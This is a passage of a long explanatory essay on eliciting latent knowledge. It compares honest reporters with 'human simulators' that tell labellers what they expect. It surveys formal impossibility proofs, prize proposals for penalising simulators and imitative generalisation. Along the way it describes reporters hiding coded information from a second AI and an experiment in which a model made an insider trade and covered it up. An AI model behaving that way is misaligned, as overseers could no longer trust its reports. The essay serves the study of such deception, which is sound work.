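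The simplicity argument therefore depends on how capable networks represent people, which nobody had established when Christiano and Hubinger wrote. It also assumes that gradient descent searches for short descriptions, which is only approximately true. If Hubinger is right about reuse, the two rules are about equally simple, and even a modest number of bad labels could determine which one the model learns.

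### What predictable mistakes are worth

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the company that checks summaries has 10,000 marks. It meant to include only short memos but accidentally included 100 long reports, each with a summary that contains a late error. The labellers passed all 100 of these summaries. The other 9,900 marks are correct. Suppose also that the honest reporter and the human simulator each give a probability of 0.99 to its own answer and 0.01 to the other.

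The two rules do equally well on the 9,900 correct marks. On each of the 100 wrong ones, the simulator gives the recorded mark a probability of 0.99 and the honest reporter gives it 0.01. The simulator's total advantage in log-likelihood is

100 × (ln 0.99 − ln 0.01) = 100 × ln 99 ≈ 460 nats

A nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, and 460 nats is about 663 bits. A model of the labeller is therefore worth including if it adds fewer than 663 bits to the description. In a network that already represents pages and readers, the rule "judge the summary by page one" may take far fewer bits.

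The simulator's advantage grows with the number of labels, but the number of bits needed to describe the labeller doesn't. At the same error rate, a million marks would give the simulator an advantage of about 66,000 bits. If Christiano's figures were reversed, giving the honest reporter a head start of 9,000 bits, about 1,360 predictable mistakes would cancel it. At an error rate of 1%, the company would collect that many in about 136,000 marks. Christiano concluded that if people keep adding data and making mistakes, training will eventually produce the simulator, however strongly it favoured honesty at the start.

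Only mistakes that a model can predict have this effect. If the labellers had pressed the wrong button on 100 random items, the simulator couldn't have predicted which ones, and both rules would have incurred the same penalty. Christiano gives the example of people who count the chairs in a room and miss one that is out of sight. If the model has no information about the hidden chair either, the wrong count doesn't favour simulation. A more capable model would detect more hidden chairs, so the same dataset would favour simulation more strongly.

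The calculation compares only two rules. A third possibility is a reporter that answers honestly except on long reports, where it copies the labellers. Such a model would be wrong about long reports but might be honest about everything else. It would fit all 10,000 marks as well as the full simulator, so the choice between them again depends on the prior. It might be only slightly longer than the honest reporter.

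### Proofs about honest training

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves formal versions of both worries. It uses causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of how the variables in a situation affect one another. Circles stand for facts about the world, squares for decisions and diamonds for rewards. An arrow from a variable to a decision means that the agent can see that variable when it decides.

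The main example is an agent that answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects all three measurements, so the agent may be able to infer it. The developers don't observe sunshine, so the reward can't depend on it directly, and the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the reward. A distribution shift might occur if the wind gauge jams and always shows zero. An agent is "robustly capable" if it chooses the answers with the highest expected reward under every such shift.

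The definitions of truthfulness and honesty use two diagrams, one for the world as it is and one for the agent's picture of it. Let Y be the variable that a question is about. An answer *y* is truthful if Y really equals *y*. It is honest if, for every alternative value *ŷ*,

P_agent(Y = *y* | what the agent sees) ≥ P_agent(Y = *ŷ* | what the agent sees)

where P_agent is the probability according to the agent's own picture. In other words, an honest answer is the agent's best guess, which may be wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that the two properties coincide for a sufficiently capable agent whose observations determine the right answer. Rewarding such an agent for true answers would also reward honest ones.

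The difficulty arises because an evaluator provides the reward. The theorems concern an agent that receives a reward of 1 if its answer matches the evaluator's and 0 otherwise. The evaluator makes a learnable mistake if, given what the agent sees, the evaluator's most probable answer differs from the most probable truth. By Theorem 5.1, if the evaluator makes such a mistake during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and simulates the evaluator. This is because the evaluator's most probable answer has a higher expected reward than the most probable truth when the two differ, so an agent that always maximises expected reward gives the evaluator's answer.

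By this definition, a late error that 90% of labellers miss leads to a learnable mistake, because "accurate" is the most probable mark on the faulty summary. An error that only 40% miss does not, because most labellers would mark the summary correctly. But training on predicted probabilities would reward a model for giving "accurate" a 40% probability, so this training can favour modelling the labellers' lapses even where Theorem 5.1 doesn't apply.

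The theorem also assumes that the agent is perfectly optimal. Training may end before a real network has learnt a rare kind of mistake. Friedl and colleagues count an agent as honest only if every answer is honest, so one learnable mistake is enough to make it dishonest by their definition. If we know only that an agent is optimal on the training cases, the proof doesn't show how it answers elsewhere. It could be the reporter that copies its labellers only on long reports.

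Theorem 5.2 covers the company's original plan, in which D contains only short memos and every mark is right. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some under a distribution shift. Friedl and colleagues compare the goal of giving the most probable true answer with the goal of giving the evaluator's answer. The same behaviour is best for both goals on the training cases, but the goals conflict on the new cases. If the training method does not favour one robustly capable agent over another, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

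"May" does not specify a probability here, so the theorem would hold whether training produced a simulator half the time or once in a billion runs. Friedl and colleagues define "indifferent" to mean that, for all the developers know, training could produce either agent. Given that assumption, it is unsurprising that training might produce the wrong one. The substantive part of the proof shows that a simulator with a perfect training record exists whenever the evaluator is fallible somewhere outside the training data.

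In their abstract, Friedl and colleagues state more broadly that no training method that depends only on an agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent. But two methods could give identical feedback to networks with different built-in tendencies. If developers had good reason to believe that one network learns honest reporting far more easily, their method wouldn't be indifferent and the theorem wouldn't cover it. That reason would have to come from something other than the training record, which is the same for both agents.

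Economists know how to reward people for revealing private information. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. Friedl and colleagues explain why such schemes don't solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The auctioneer has to hand over the item to the winner, so the auction itself rewards honest bidding. A deployed model usually gets no reward for an answer, but its owners still need it to be honest.

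### Making honest translation pay for itself

In 2021 Christiano proposed a three-step remedy meant to address simplicity, the choice between rules that fit equally well, and learnable errors.

He began with the simplicity gap. The proposed network has one model of the world and two outputs, one that answers honestly and one that predicts what a person would say. We can think of specifying the network in two stages. The first stage fixes both outputs and the half of the world model that contains nothing about how people answer questions. The second stage fills in the rest, on the condition that the two outputs agree on a set of questions that people answer correctly.

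This condition saves bits, because most imaginable people wouldn't use words correctly. If only a fraction 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ of possible models of people would do so, requiring agreement shortens the description of people by 10,000 bits. Let N be the trillion bits that describe the world. The first stage takes N/2 + 11,000 bits and the second N/2 − 10,000, for a total of N + 1,000, the same as the human simulator alone. The bits saved in describing people therefore offset the longer description of honest translation, but give honesty no advantage.

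The next step tries to favour honesty by using two ways of labelling. In the simple process, one person labels the data, like the three-minute reader. The complex process might combine recordings, several people and help from AI systems, and it catches some of the simple process's mistakes. The network must fit the corrected labels, so its main output can't be a simulation of the simple process. Christiano supposed that simulating the complex process takes 2,000 bits. A network that uses this simulation for both outputs then takes N + 2,000 bits, while one that pairs an honest output with a simulation of the simple process still takes N + 1,000. The network with the honest output is therefore 1,000 bits shorter, on assumptions that Christiano called "somewhat-heroic".

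The last step concerns the mistakes that even the complex process makes. Christiano wanted to remove only those that the model could recognise as mistakes, since the others don't reward simulation. People would compare pairs of answers and record a judgement only when they were confident that one was better. They could also ask the model to explain how they might have gone wrong, and leave out a label if the explanation was plausible. He thought the details of the proposal were unlikely to survive, but hoped that something had been learnt from each step.

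Hubinger examined the first step by looking for rival networks that would take fewer bits to describe than the intended one, and found several. Some rely on the fact that the agreement condition adds almost nothing to the network's description. A rival can instead include a similar condition, such as one requiring its picture of the world to predict one part of each training video from another part. Only a very accurate picture could do that, so the condition saves a huge number of bits. The honest network can include both this condition and the agreement condition. But a picture that accurate already determines much of how people use language, so the agreement condition then saves too few bits to offset those needed to describe the honest translation.

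Hubinger's patch was to require agreement on all possible inputs instead of only the training data, so that the condition contains no information about the actual world. But people would get many of those questions wrong, and the two outputs should disagree on those. The condition must therefore apply only to questions that a person would understand. This creates what Hubinger calls the "rocks for brains" problem, in which a network satisfies the condition trivially by modelling people as understanding nothing. Because such a simple model of people is enough, the condition no longer saves enough bits to offset those the translation requires. Hubinger considered this close to fatal for the patched version, as the problem with training videos was for the original. He suggested finding a class of basic factual questions that one can specify without a model of people, and didn't expect this to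 be very hard.

Another gap was that a network might make agreement easier by representing people who avoid complicated situations, such as living for a million years. Hubinger found a change that doubles the number of bits this trick requires, but he wasn't sure this would always be enough. He also had no satisfactory answer to the possibility that splitting the picture of the world into two parts would take many bits.

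A blunter approach is to stop the model from learning enough about people to simulate them, which Christiano considers in *Avoiding the instrumental policy by hiding information about humans* (2021). Developers would withhold facts about what people are like or how the training works, hoping to make honest answering the easier rule to learn. This would be hard with a language model, since it learns from text that people wrote and can infer a good deal about them from it.

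### Penalising human simulators

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for solutions to ELK. It reports that it received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 to 56, including 24 honourable mentions. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome the counterexamples already published, but the judges still found a new counterexample for each family of ideas. Most proposals were regularisers, which are extra rewards or penalties that make training favour some of the rules that fit the labels over others.

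One idea was to reward a reporter whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state. A human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same, so it should earn less of this reward. But a simulator could still earn the reward by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose which of the situations a person would consider possible to describe. Its answers would then vary without tracking the facts.

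Several entrants proposed training a second AI to do some task with the help of the reporter's answers, such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state, and rewarding the reporter when the second AI succeeds. Honest answers would help the second AI, but so would a code, which the reporter could hide in its choice of words or in its answers to questions that people can't settle. Restricting the wording and requiring consistent answers would make this harder. In the Center's remaining counterexample, the reporter encodes information by choosing among consistent stories, which can differ on whether any tampering took place.

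Another proposal relied on continuity. Suppose a thief raises a screen in front of the camera to show it a film of the diamond, and does so faster on each attempt until the movement fits between two frames. What happens in the vault changes only slightly from one attempt to the next, so an honest reporter's answers should change only slightly too. A human simulator reports a theft until the screen is fast enough, then reports that the diamond is safe. One could penalise such jumps between cases where the predictor's internal states are close together. However, a predictor might store its information as something like sentences. A small change to its state, such as adding the word "not", could then greatly change the facts it represents, and the penalty would fall on the honest reporter.

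Other families of proposals met similar difficulties:

| Proposal | Why it might favour honesty | How a simulator could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Penalise reporters that developers can easily adapt to predict people | A human simulator contains a model of human reasoning | It could contain that model in a scrambled form that is hard to adapt |
| Penalise reporters that use many of the predictor's internal values | A few values may settle the facts, while a simulator needs to know what the camera shows | In some cases, fewer values reveal what a person will believe than what is true |
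| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter uses it | Compression may discard the details needed to predict a person | The best compression may itself work by predicting what a person believes |
| Train on a series of increasingly careful judges | The reporter may extrapolate to the truth | It may learn to predict a judge better than any in training who still misses some tampering |

Many of these counterexamples assume that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating honestly. A scrambled simulator, for example, is more complex than a plain one, and it beats an honest reporter only if its penalty is still smaller. If honest translation can reuse what the model has learnt about language, as Hubinger thought plausible, the added complexity may be enough to make the scrambled simulator lose. The counterexamples show that the penalties can't guarantee honesty, but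 not how well they would work on an ordinary network.

One of the prize-winning ideas was to train a series of predictors, each slightly more capable than the last, with a reporter for each. For a very simple predictor, honest translation may be the easiest rule to learn. If each later predictor differs only a little from the one before, adjusting an honest reporter may always be a smaller change than replacing it with a simulator. The Alignment Research Center notes that many machine-learning researchers similarly hope that a system that is honest early in training will stay honest because the updates are small. Its counterexample is a predictor that begins to use an entirely new way of modelling the world alongside the old one. An honest reporter would need a second translation for the new part, and adding a human simulator for that part alone might be simpler. The reporter would then be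 honest about some of what the predictor represents and simulate people about the rest.

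## The case that a model will learn to answer honestly

Optimists expect a trained model to report honestly on nearly everything it represents. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who used to work at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, argues in *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?* that language models have turned out well-meaning and that their written reasoning is "by and large honest". Jan Leike, who leads an alignment research team at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), "This is the most optimistic I've been about alignment". Even Hubinger, who argues the opposite in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, thinks most current models are "pretty well aligned".

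A human simulator could perform as well as an honest model on questions whose answers people can check, so optimists also need reasons to expect honesty on questions people can't check.

### Truth as a concept the model already has

A concept is salient in a model if the model represents it clearly and relies on it for many predictions. If truth is salient after pretraining, a little more training might connect it to the model's answers, and the honest reporter would be the simpler rule to learn.

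Keeping track of truth helps a network that only predicts text if true statements tend to occur together and false ones do too. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) calls this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. As an invented example, say half of all writers are reliable and get each fact right with probability 0.95, while the other half get it right with probability 0.5. Before reading anything, a model should expect the next statement to be true with probability 0.725. This rises to about 0.89 after three true statements and falls to about 0.5 after three false ones. The model can make this adjustment only if it can judge whether the earlier statements were true, and the same judgement is useful in passages on chemistry or geography. In Llama 3, an open model with eight billion parameters, earlier false sentences affected the model's predictions. But the proposed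 mechanism comes from a much simpler network and depends on a particular way of generating text, so the paper treats it as a proof of concept.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) bases a training method on the idea that pretrained models already represent truthfulness. The method, internal coherence maximisation, uses no human labels. It searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. Labels that follow a concept the model already has should be easier to predict, so the search should find labels that all follow a single concept.

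That concept may not be truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) points out that a dataset may contain features that are more salient to the model than truthfulness and that people can't detect. If one of the company's summary writers makes most of the errors, a model might sort the summaries by writing style. Correct human labels would rule out sorting by a style that is unrelated to accuracy, but not by one that happens to predict accuracy throughout D.

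Sounding true is a harder feature to rule out. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a test in which a model is shown obviously true or false claims, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan, and must then judge surprising ones, such as the true claim that a day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there. During pretraining, the model switched back and forth between tracking what is true and tracking what sounds true, so more training didn't steadily improve its judgement. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) notes that models repeat falsehoods common among people, as one would expect if the training objective has no built-in preference for truth.

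The co-occurrence argument is similarly limited, because it explains only why a model would learn to recognise what reliable authors say. Their statements are usually true, but reliable authors can share a mistake. A model that simulates very good labellers by reporting what these authors would write would repeat that mistake.

A model can also represent the truth without reporting it. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared what a model had been told with what it then claimed, using a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1. Training on human feedback for immediate user satisfaction reduced the association from 0.575 to 0.269. The paper concludes that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth, more than confused about it. This training rewarded satisfaction, so the result doesn't show that training on correct labels would have the same effect.

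The salience argument weakens the case for the human simulator on subjects that people write about knowledgeably, because the model may already have most of the translation that Christiano feared would take 10,000 bits. The argument helps much less with something like the transistor attack on the vault, because no author has described it and the model has never had to distinguish "true" from "what a reliable author would write".

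### What it costs to simulate a labeller

A model has to find an error on page one itself to predict that a labeller will catch it. If the labeller has only three minutes to read, the model must also work out how far they get. On this view, a human simulator is an honest reporter with an extra part that represents the labeller's limits. On one-page memos that part never changes an answer, so training does not reward the model for having it. Under a simplicity prior, even ten extra bits to specify that part would make the simulator about a thousand times less probable than the honest reporter.

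Learnable errors could offset the extra bits the simulator needs to represent the reader's limits, since each error saves it about 6.6 bits in the earlier calculation. If representing those limits takes 200 bits, 31 errors would save more than that. The company can therefore tolerate at most 30 such errors in a dataset of any size, which is about one in 33,000 if there are a million marks. It can try to keep them out of D by using only short documents and marks the labeller is sure of.

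Some obvious ways of selecting labels won't meet this demanding standard. If the company keeps a mark only when two labellers agree, it removes most random slips but keeps the mistakes that both labellers make for the same reason. Two labellers paid by the same first-page reviewer, for example, will often both leave a late error unmarked. Leike's optimism has a related limit. He describes current work as alignment "on easy mode" because people can still read and understand what models produce, which they must do to make training data and measure progress.

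Christiano gives the best reply to the argument that simulating a labeller takes a lot of extra computation. He points out that a model which already predicts people needs little extra machinery to simulate a labeller. If the labels are written answers, an honest reporter also needs some model of the labeller, because it must predict how the labeller would word them. Asking labellers only for "accurate" or "inaccurate" removes this need.

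Careful selection can therefore remove the reward for simulating people, and a small difference in simplicity may then decide what the model learns. The argument that honesty is simpler is most convincing when the model and the labeller use the same concepts to answer a question, as they probably do with the cost of a bridge. When the model uses concepts that people lack, honest reporting also needs an extra part, which may be larger than the one needed to simulate people.

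### Values carried over by imitation

Human answers also reflect what people care about. A labeller who wants to help will usually give helpful answers, and a model can learn to give similar ones without anybody defining helpfulness. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) states that "an agent imitating aligned human behavior sufficiently well should be aligned as well", where "aligned" means behaving as the user intends.

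Leike and colleagues had several doubts about imitation and preferred to train a model of people's judgements and use it to reward an agent. Imitation requires demonstrations from experts, which may cost more than judgements from ordinary users. People's actions reveal little of the intuition and planning behind them. An imitator also has to behave well in situations its data don't cover. Even a perfect imitator can only perform as well as the people it copies. They concluded that imitation was unlikely to be competitive in the longer term, though agents trained this way might help with research. They also thought alignment might be easier for agents that had already learnt concepts such as fairness and cooperation.

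In *Alignment By Default* (2020), John Wentworth asked whether a powerful learner would pick up human values from unlabelled data. He put the chance of AI turning out aligned without special measures at about 10%. Some people have since become more confident. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Garriga-Alonso saying that a pretrained model "understands human values fairly innately now". It also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has written that models "inherit a vast range of humanlike motivations" from pretraining.

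Understanding values is not the same as acting on them, and the 2018 argument applies only if the people being imitated behave well. The labeller described earlier shades the truth for pay by marking only the errors that the first-page reviewer will confirm. A model that faithfully imitates this labeller will also shade the truth, even when nobody is paying, and better imitation would only reproduce the habit more closely. The labeller may care about accuracy and mark every error under a fairer pay scheme, but the marks made under the current scheme don't show this.

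In an experiment by Apollo Research, a language model acting as a trader learned of a coming merger from a colleague who warned it about insider trading. Another colleague told it that everyone was counting on it, and the model bought the shares. Garriga-Alonso thinks the model inferred that its employers wanted it to make the trade and cover it up. He points out that the rate of such behaviour fell to nearly 0% when instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100% when they strongly encouraged it, which he takes as evidence that models try to do what people want. If he is right, models also respond to unspoken pressure much as a compliant employee would, and may be less honest when their superiors seem to want them to be.

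The argument from imitation is stronger for pretraining than for labelling. Pretraining text comes from many people with different employers and motives, including some who condemn shading the truth, while the labels in D may all come from people with the same reviewer and the same pay.

### Many signals with one goal in common

The company could combine several kinds of supervision, such as marks from hurried labellers, marks from experts, and summaries in which it has planted errors. A rule that copies the hurried labellers would do badly on the planted errors, whereas an accurate checker should do reasonably well on all three. If the signals have little in common except the intended goal, a model that fits them all may have to pursue that goal.

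Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, develop this idea into a framework they call Aligned-PAC learning. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and PAC theory studies how many examples a learner needs to do well on new examples of the same kind. In an earlier and more reassuring paper with Shammah, *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020), they claimed to prove that most learning algorithms then in use don't suffer from what they called "strategic" misalignment. *Alignment via Generalization* stresses that a model can fail without any deception if its training objective is incomplete.

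Its main example is a car that learns by imitating human drivers. The car may learn to roll through stop signs, as many people do. It may also improve its average score by predicting more exactly where people drive on a wide road, while getting worse at avoiding rare hazards. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua would instead give the car many separate requirements, which they call proxies. Each proxy has a loss function ℓ that scores behaviour, a distribution P of situations, and a threshold τ for the highest acceptable average loss. If T is a distribution over proxies, the aim is to find a model *h* that minimises

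Pr₍ℓ,P,τ₎∼T [ Eₓ∼P ℓ(h, x) > τ ]

This is the probability that the model fails a requirement drawn at random from T. Once the car imitates ordinary driving well enough, imitating it better brings no further benefit and can't make up for failing to avoid hazards. Ordinary PAC learning is the special case where there is one proxy and we minimise its average loss.

The learner sees *n* proxies drawn from T and may use a total of *m* examples from them. Sample complexity is the number of examples it needs, and proxy complexity is the number of proxies it must see to do well on other proxies from T. For the company, a thousand more marks from the same hurried labellers would increase *m*, while a new kind of test would increase *n*.

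Some of the paper's results are about testing a finished model. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, and the company draws 120 new requirements and tests the model on 35 fresh examples of each. A model that misses more than 5% of all requirements by a margin above 0.1 has at most a 5% chance of passing all 120 tests. Measuring how much worse a model does on new requirements than on its training ones can take far more requirements. With the simplest method in the paper, about 14,000 new ones are enough to estimate the gap in average squared violation to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that, in the worst case, the number needed by any method must grow with the inverse square of the allowed error.

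Their training method, proxy-boosting, trains a model, checks it on fresh examples of each requirement, and gives more weight to those it does badly on before training the next model. After many rounds, it answers each case with a model chosen at random from the series. The guarantee is that this mixture will probably meet every training requirement on average, though individual models may not. It rests on two assumptions:

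- A single model exists that meets almost every requirement in T with some room to spare.
- For any weighting of the training requirements, the learner can find a model whose weighted average loss is close to the lowest possible, with an error smaller than that room.

The second assumption is hard for ordinary training to meet. The number of rounds may also be large, and each round trains a model. With 100 requirements, a difference of 0.1 between the room to spare and the learner's error, and 95% confidence, the theorem calls for about 24,000 rounds.

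The guarantee covers only the requirements used in training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many a learner must see before success on them extends to the rest of T. A simple counting argument gives a discouraging answer. Suppose the learner chooses among all rules that take 10,000 bits to write down, and we can measure exactly whether a rule meets a requirement. A rule that fails more than 5% of requirements passes *n* random ones with probability at most 0.95ⁿ. To be 95% sure that no such rule passes them all, the company would need about 135,000 requirements. Real networks may need far fewer, since training doesn't treat all rules alike, but nobody has shown how many, so the framework makes the optimistic claim precise without proving it.

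A human simulator could also satisfy varied requirements if it can tell which one it faces. It could predict the hurried labeller's judgement when a hurried labeller marks the answer, and the expert's when an expert does. It could also catch planted errors, because the labels for those are correct. The first assumption would therefore hold for both this model and an honest one. To favour honesty, the company would have to hide which process will judge each answer, or hold back requirements that a model can't meet by recognising a familiar judge.

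All the guarantees are relative to T, and the requirements in T may have more in common than the intended goal. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua warn that a large collection may consist of near-duplicates, and that an AI system that writes requirements may have the same blind spots as the model it tests. People who write requirements can also share incentives. If everyone who designs a test for the summary checker earns a bonus when the product launches, a model that is lenient about late errors may pass every test, including the held-out ones. Someone with no stake in the launch would be more likely to write a requirement that this model fails.

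## How imitative generalisation works

When the honest reporter and the human simulator fit the labels equally well, the network's prior determines which one ordinary training produces. Imitative generalisation lets people make that choice instead. *Learning the prior* (Christiano, 2020) set out the idea, and Barnes explained a simplified version in 2021. In both versions, people decide how to generalise from D to D', and the network imitates people only on questions from the same pool as those it will later answer.

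### From past questions to future ones

Christiano uses forecasting as an example. D contains questions from the last few years whose outcomes we know, and D' contains questions about the coming years that matter for planning. The usual approach fits a network to D and runs it on D'. Its forecasts depend on details of the training procedure, such as whether it favours small weights, and none of these details resembles the judgement of a person who has learnt everything D can teach.

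If D and D' were both small, we wouldn't need machine learning, because we could hire someone to study all of D and then forecast every question in D'. If D were small but D' were large, we could pay people who had studied D to forecast a random sample of D', train a network to predict their forecasts, and use the network for the rest. The people would generalise from past to future, and the network would only have to generalise from the random sample to the rest of D', so it would face no distribution shift.

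Nobody can study a D with billions of examples, so Christiano proposes compressing its lessons into a hypothesis, z, that a person takes as given when answering a question. For forecasting, z might be a few pages of background assumptions, estimates of empirical quantities and rules for extrapolating trends. A person who has never seen D can still judge how plausible those pages are and work out what they imply about one question at a time. A computer finds the pages that best fit D.

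### The algorithm

The scheme needs two kinds of judgement from people. One is the human prior, H_prior(z), expressed as a log probability. The other is the human likelihood, H_L(y | x, z), which is the log probability that a person gives to answer y to question x, assuming that z is true. People can't judge every candidate z against every item in D, so developers train two networks, M_prior and M_L, to predict what people would say. The steps are:

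1. Ask people how plausible various candidate hypotheses are, and how plausible the recorded answers in D are if a given hypothesis is true. Train M_prior and M_L on these judgements.
2. Search for the hypothesis z* that maximises M_prior(z) + Σ M_L(y | x, z), where the sum covers every question and answer in D.
3. While the search is running, keep collecting judgements about the hypotheses it has reached, and retrain both networks on them.
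4. Give z* to people and have them answer a random sample of questions from D'.
5. Train a final network to imitate those answers, and use it on the rest of D'.

Step 3 is there because the search changes which hypotheses the two networks have to evaluate. A network trained on people's opinions of early candidates may be wrong about later ones that look quite different. The search also selects for high scores, so without fresh human judgements it would tend to find hypotheses that M_prior overrates.

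Unlike an ordinary classifier, M_L learns to predict what a person would say given x and z, whether or not that matches the recorded answer. A reader asked Christiano what would stop this network from storing facts about D itself, which would make z unnecessary. He replied that such facts wouldn't improve its score, because the person it predicts knows only what z contains. A fact can therefore affect the predictions only if it is in z, where people can read it.

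For the summary-checking company, z could define an accurate summary as one that agrees with the document, or as one that a three-minute reader would approve. The two definitions can't be told apart on short memos, but people would find the first far more plausible, at least if they have no stake in the answer. They would then read a sample of the twelve-page reports in full and mark the summaries, and the final network would learn from those marks. People learn nothing from z here, so the company could have paid for careful marks on long reports without it. Imitative generalisation is meant for questions that people can't answer until they have learnt something from D.

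### Huskies on grass

Barnes's example is closer to that situation. Some labellers know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart, and they have no guide. They have a set of labelled photographs, D, in which every husky happens to be on snow. In the unlabelled set, D', some huskies are on grass. Here z is a set of written instructions for labelling the photographs.

Consider two versions of the instructions for huskies, with invented scores in natural logarithms:

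| Instructions | Human log prior | Log likelihood on D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf | −5 | −10 | −15 |
| A picture with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky | −15 | −10 | −25 |

The log likelihood would be −10 if people following the instructions gave a probability of 0.95 to each recorded label for 195 photographs. Both versions fit D equally well, so they differ only in the human prior. The wolf-like dog version has a log prior 10 higher, which makes it about 22,000 times as probable as the white pixels version.

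A network's own prior could reverse the result. Counting white pixels is easy for a network to learn, while recognising a wolf-like dog requires detectors for fur, ears and overall shape. If the network's log priors were −14 for the dog and −6 for the pixels, the totals would be −24 and −16, and the pixels would score higher by 8.

The two rules disagree on D'. Shown a husky on grass, labellers with the first set of instructions would call it a husky, and the final network would learn to do the same. A network that had learnt to count white pixels would label it as not a husky, and might label a poodle on snow as one. Three photographs of huskies on grass in D would have been enough to overturn the network's bias towards the wrong rule, if the right rule gave each label a probability of 0.95 and the wrong rule 0.05.

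*Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* acknowledges that the example is artificial. In practice, one would give the labellers a book about dogs or let them study D and take notes. The scheme becomes useful when there are very many breeds, or when the link between appearance and breed is too complicated to pick up from a few examples. The scheme also assumes that the networks can imitate most of what people do on familiar kinds of question. With weaker networks, the answers on D' would depend partly on what the networks fail to learn about people.

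### Comparing pairs

Few people could say whether their log prior for a description of huskies is −5 or −8. Barnes would instead show raters two hypotheses and ask which is more plausible, or show them two labelled examples and ask which fits a given hypothesis better. Developers can then fit a network that gives each item a score *s*, as they do when they train a reward model on human feedback. A common formula for the probability that a rater prefers z₁ to z₂ is

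1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂))

Only differences between scores matter here, which suits the search, since adding the same constant to every prior wouldn't change which hypothesis wins.

The sizes of the differences matter because the search adds the prior to the likelihood. If an implausible hypothesis fits D better than a plausible one, the result depends on how much less plausible it is. Simple choices measure large gaps poorly. With a gap of 10, the formula implies that a rater would prefer the white pixels about once in 22,000 comparisons, and a few hundred comparisons couldn't distinguish this from a gap of 20. Developers could include hypotheses of intermediate plausibility and add up the smaller gaps. Christiano suggests asking people for the ratio of two priors, which gives the size of the gap directly if people can judge the ratio.

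### The match with Bayesian updating

If the items in D are independent once we assume z, Bayes' rule in logarithms is

log p(z | D) = log p(z) + Σ log p(y | x, z) − log p(D)

The last term is the same for every z, so the hypothesis that maximises the first two also has the highest posterior. If the networks predict people well, z* is the hypothesis that a person would find most probable after carefully updating on all of D. Statisticians call this a maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

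A MAP estimate keeps only the winner, even when several hypotheses are almost as good. Christiano wanted z to express uncertainty as well. In a forecast about an epidemic, z might state that each infected person infects between two and three others, with every value in that range equally likely. On this reading z is a probability distribution over simpler hypotheses *h*, and the quantity to maximise becomes

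Σ E_h∼z [log p(y | x, h)] − KL(z ‖ prior)

The first part is the average log likelihood of the hypotheses in z. The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much z differs from the prior and is zero when they are the same. The distribution that maximises this expression is the Bayesian posterior.

Barnes writes that imitative generalisation would then match a correct Bayesian update. This holds only if people's judgements supply the average in the formula, which they may not do if people judge items one at a time. For example, z might divide its probability equally between "this coin always lands heads" and "this coin always lands tails", while D contains one head and one tail. The data rule out both hypotheses, but a person who takes z as given and looks at each toss separately would give each result a probability of 0.5, so z would seem plausible. For an exact match, the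 raters would need to score each hypothesis within z separately.

The 2022 review *Notes on Learning the Prior* expresses doubt that the published descriptions could produce anything other than a MAP estimate. Barnes said in an interview with Filan (2021) that producing a MAP estimate was not the intention.

### What can still go wrong in the final network

Even with a perfect z*, the final network might not always do what people would do. Suppose it learns from N human answers and then answers 10N more questions from the same pool. Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out in reply to Christiano that the network could give a catastrophic answer at random with probability 1/(10N). It would have about a 90% chance of giving no catastrophic answers during training, and about a 63% chance of giving at least one in use.

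Christiano agreed. Drawing training questions from the same pool guarantees good answers only on average, and he regards rare failures as a separate problem. One way to reduce them is adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a network fail and then train it on them. But developers need to be able to recognise the failures. For questions that people can't otherwise answer, z* supplies the knowledge needed to do so, and Christiano therefore thinks imitative generalisation would turn an intractable problem into a familiar one.

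*Notes on Learning the Prior* offers less reassurance, because real questions don't come from a fixed pool and a network might work out from their content that training is over. The review also cites Rohin Shah, who observed that a system with an incentive to generalise as people do could still have other aims and give human answers only as a means to them.

### Reading a long z

A few pages could explain how to recognise huskies, but everything a large network has learnt from billions of examples might fill a library. Christiano and Barnes would use two existing proposals, amplification and debate, to help people use a z too long to read in full.

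Amplification divides a question into smaller ones. In Barnes's example, deciding where to go on holiday depends on which climates you like, what the flights cost and whether your passport is ready. If you could copy yourself, you could pass each of these questions to a copy, who could pass parts of it to further copies. To approximate this tree of copies, developers first train a model to imitate a person doing small tasks. They then give the person the model as an assistant (amplification) and train a second model to imitate the pair (distillation). The second model becomes the person's new assistant, and the process repeats.

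In debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers while a person judges. One copy might recommend a destination, the other object that your passport won't be ready, and the first reply that paying for a faster passport costs less than flying to the alternative. The judge follows only one path through the tree of possible arguments. If each copy attacks the weakest point in the other's case, a claim that survives on that path would probably survive on the others too. Geoffrey Irving created debate while working on similar ideas with Christiano.

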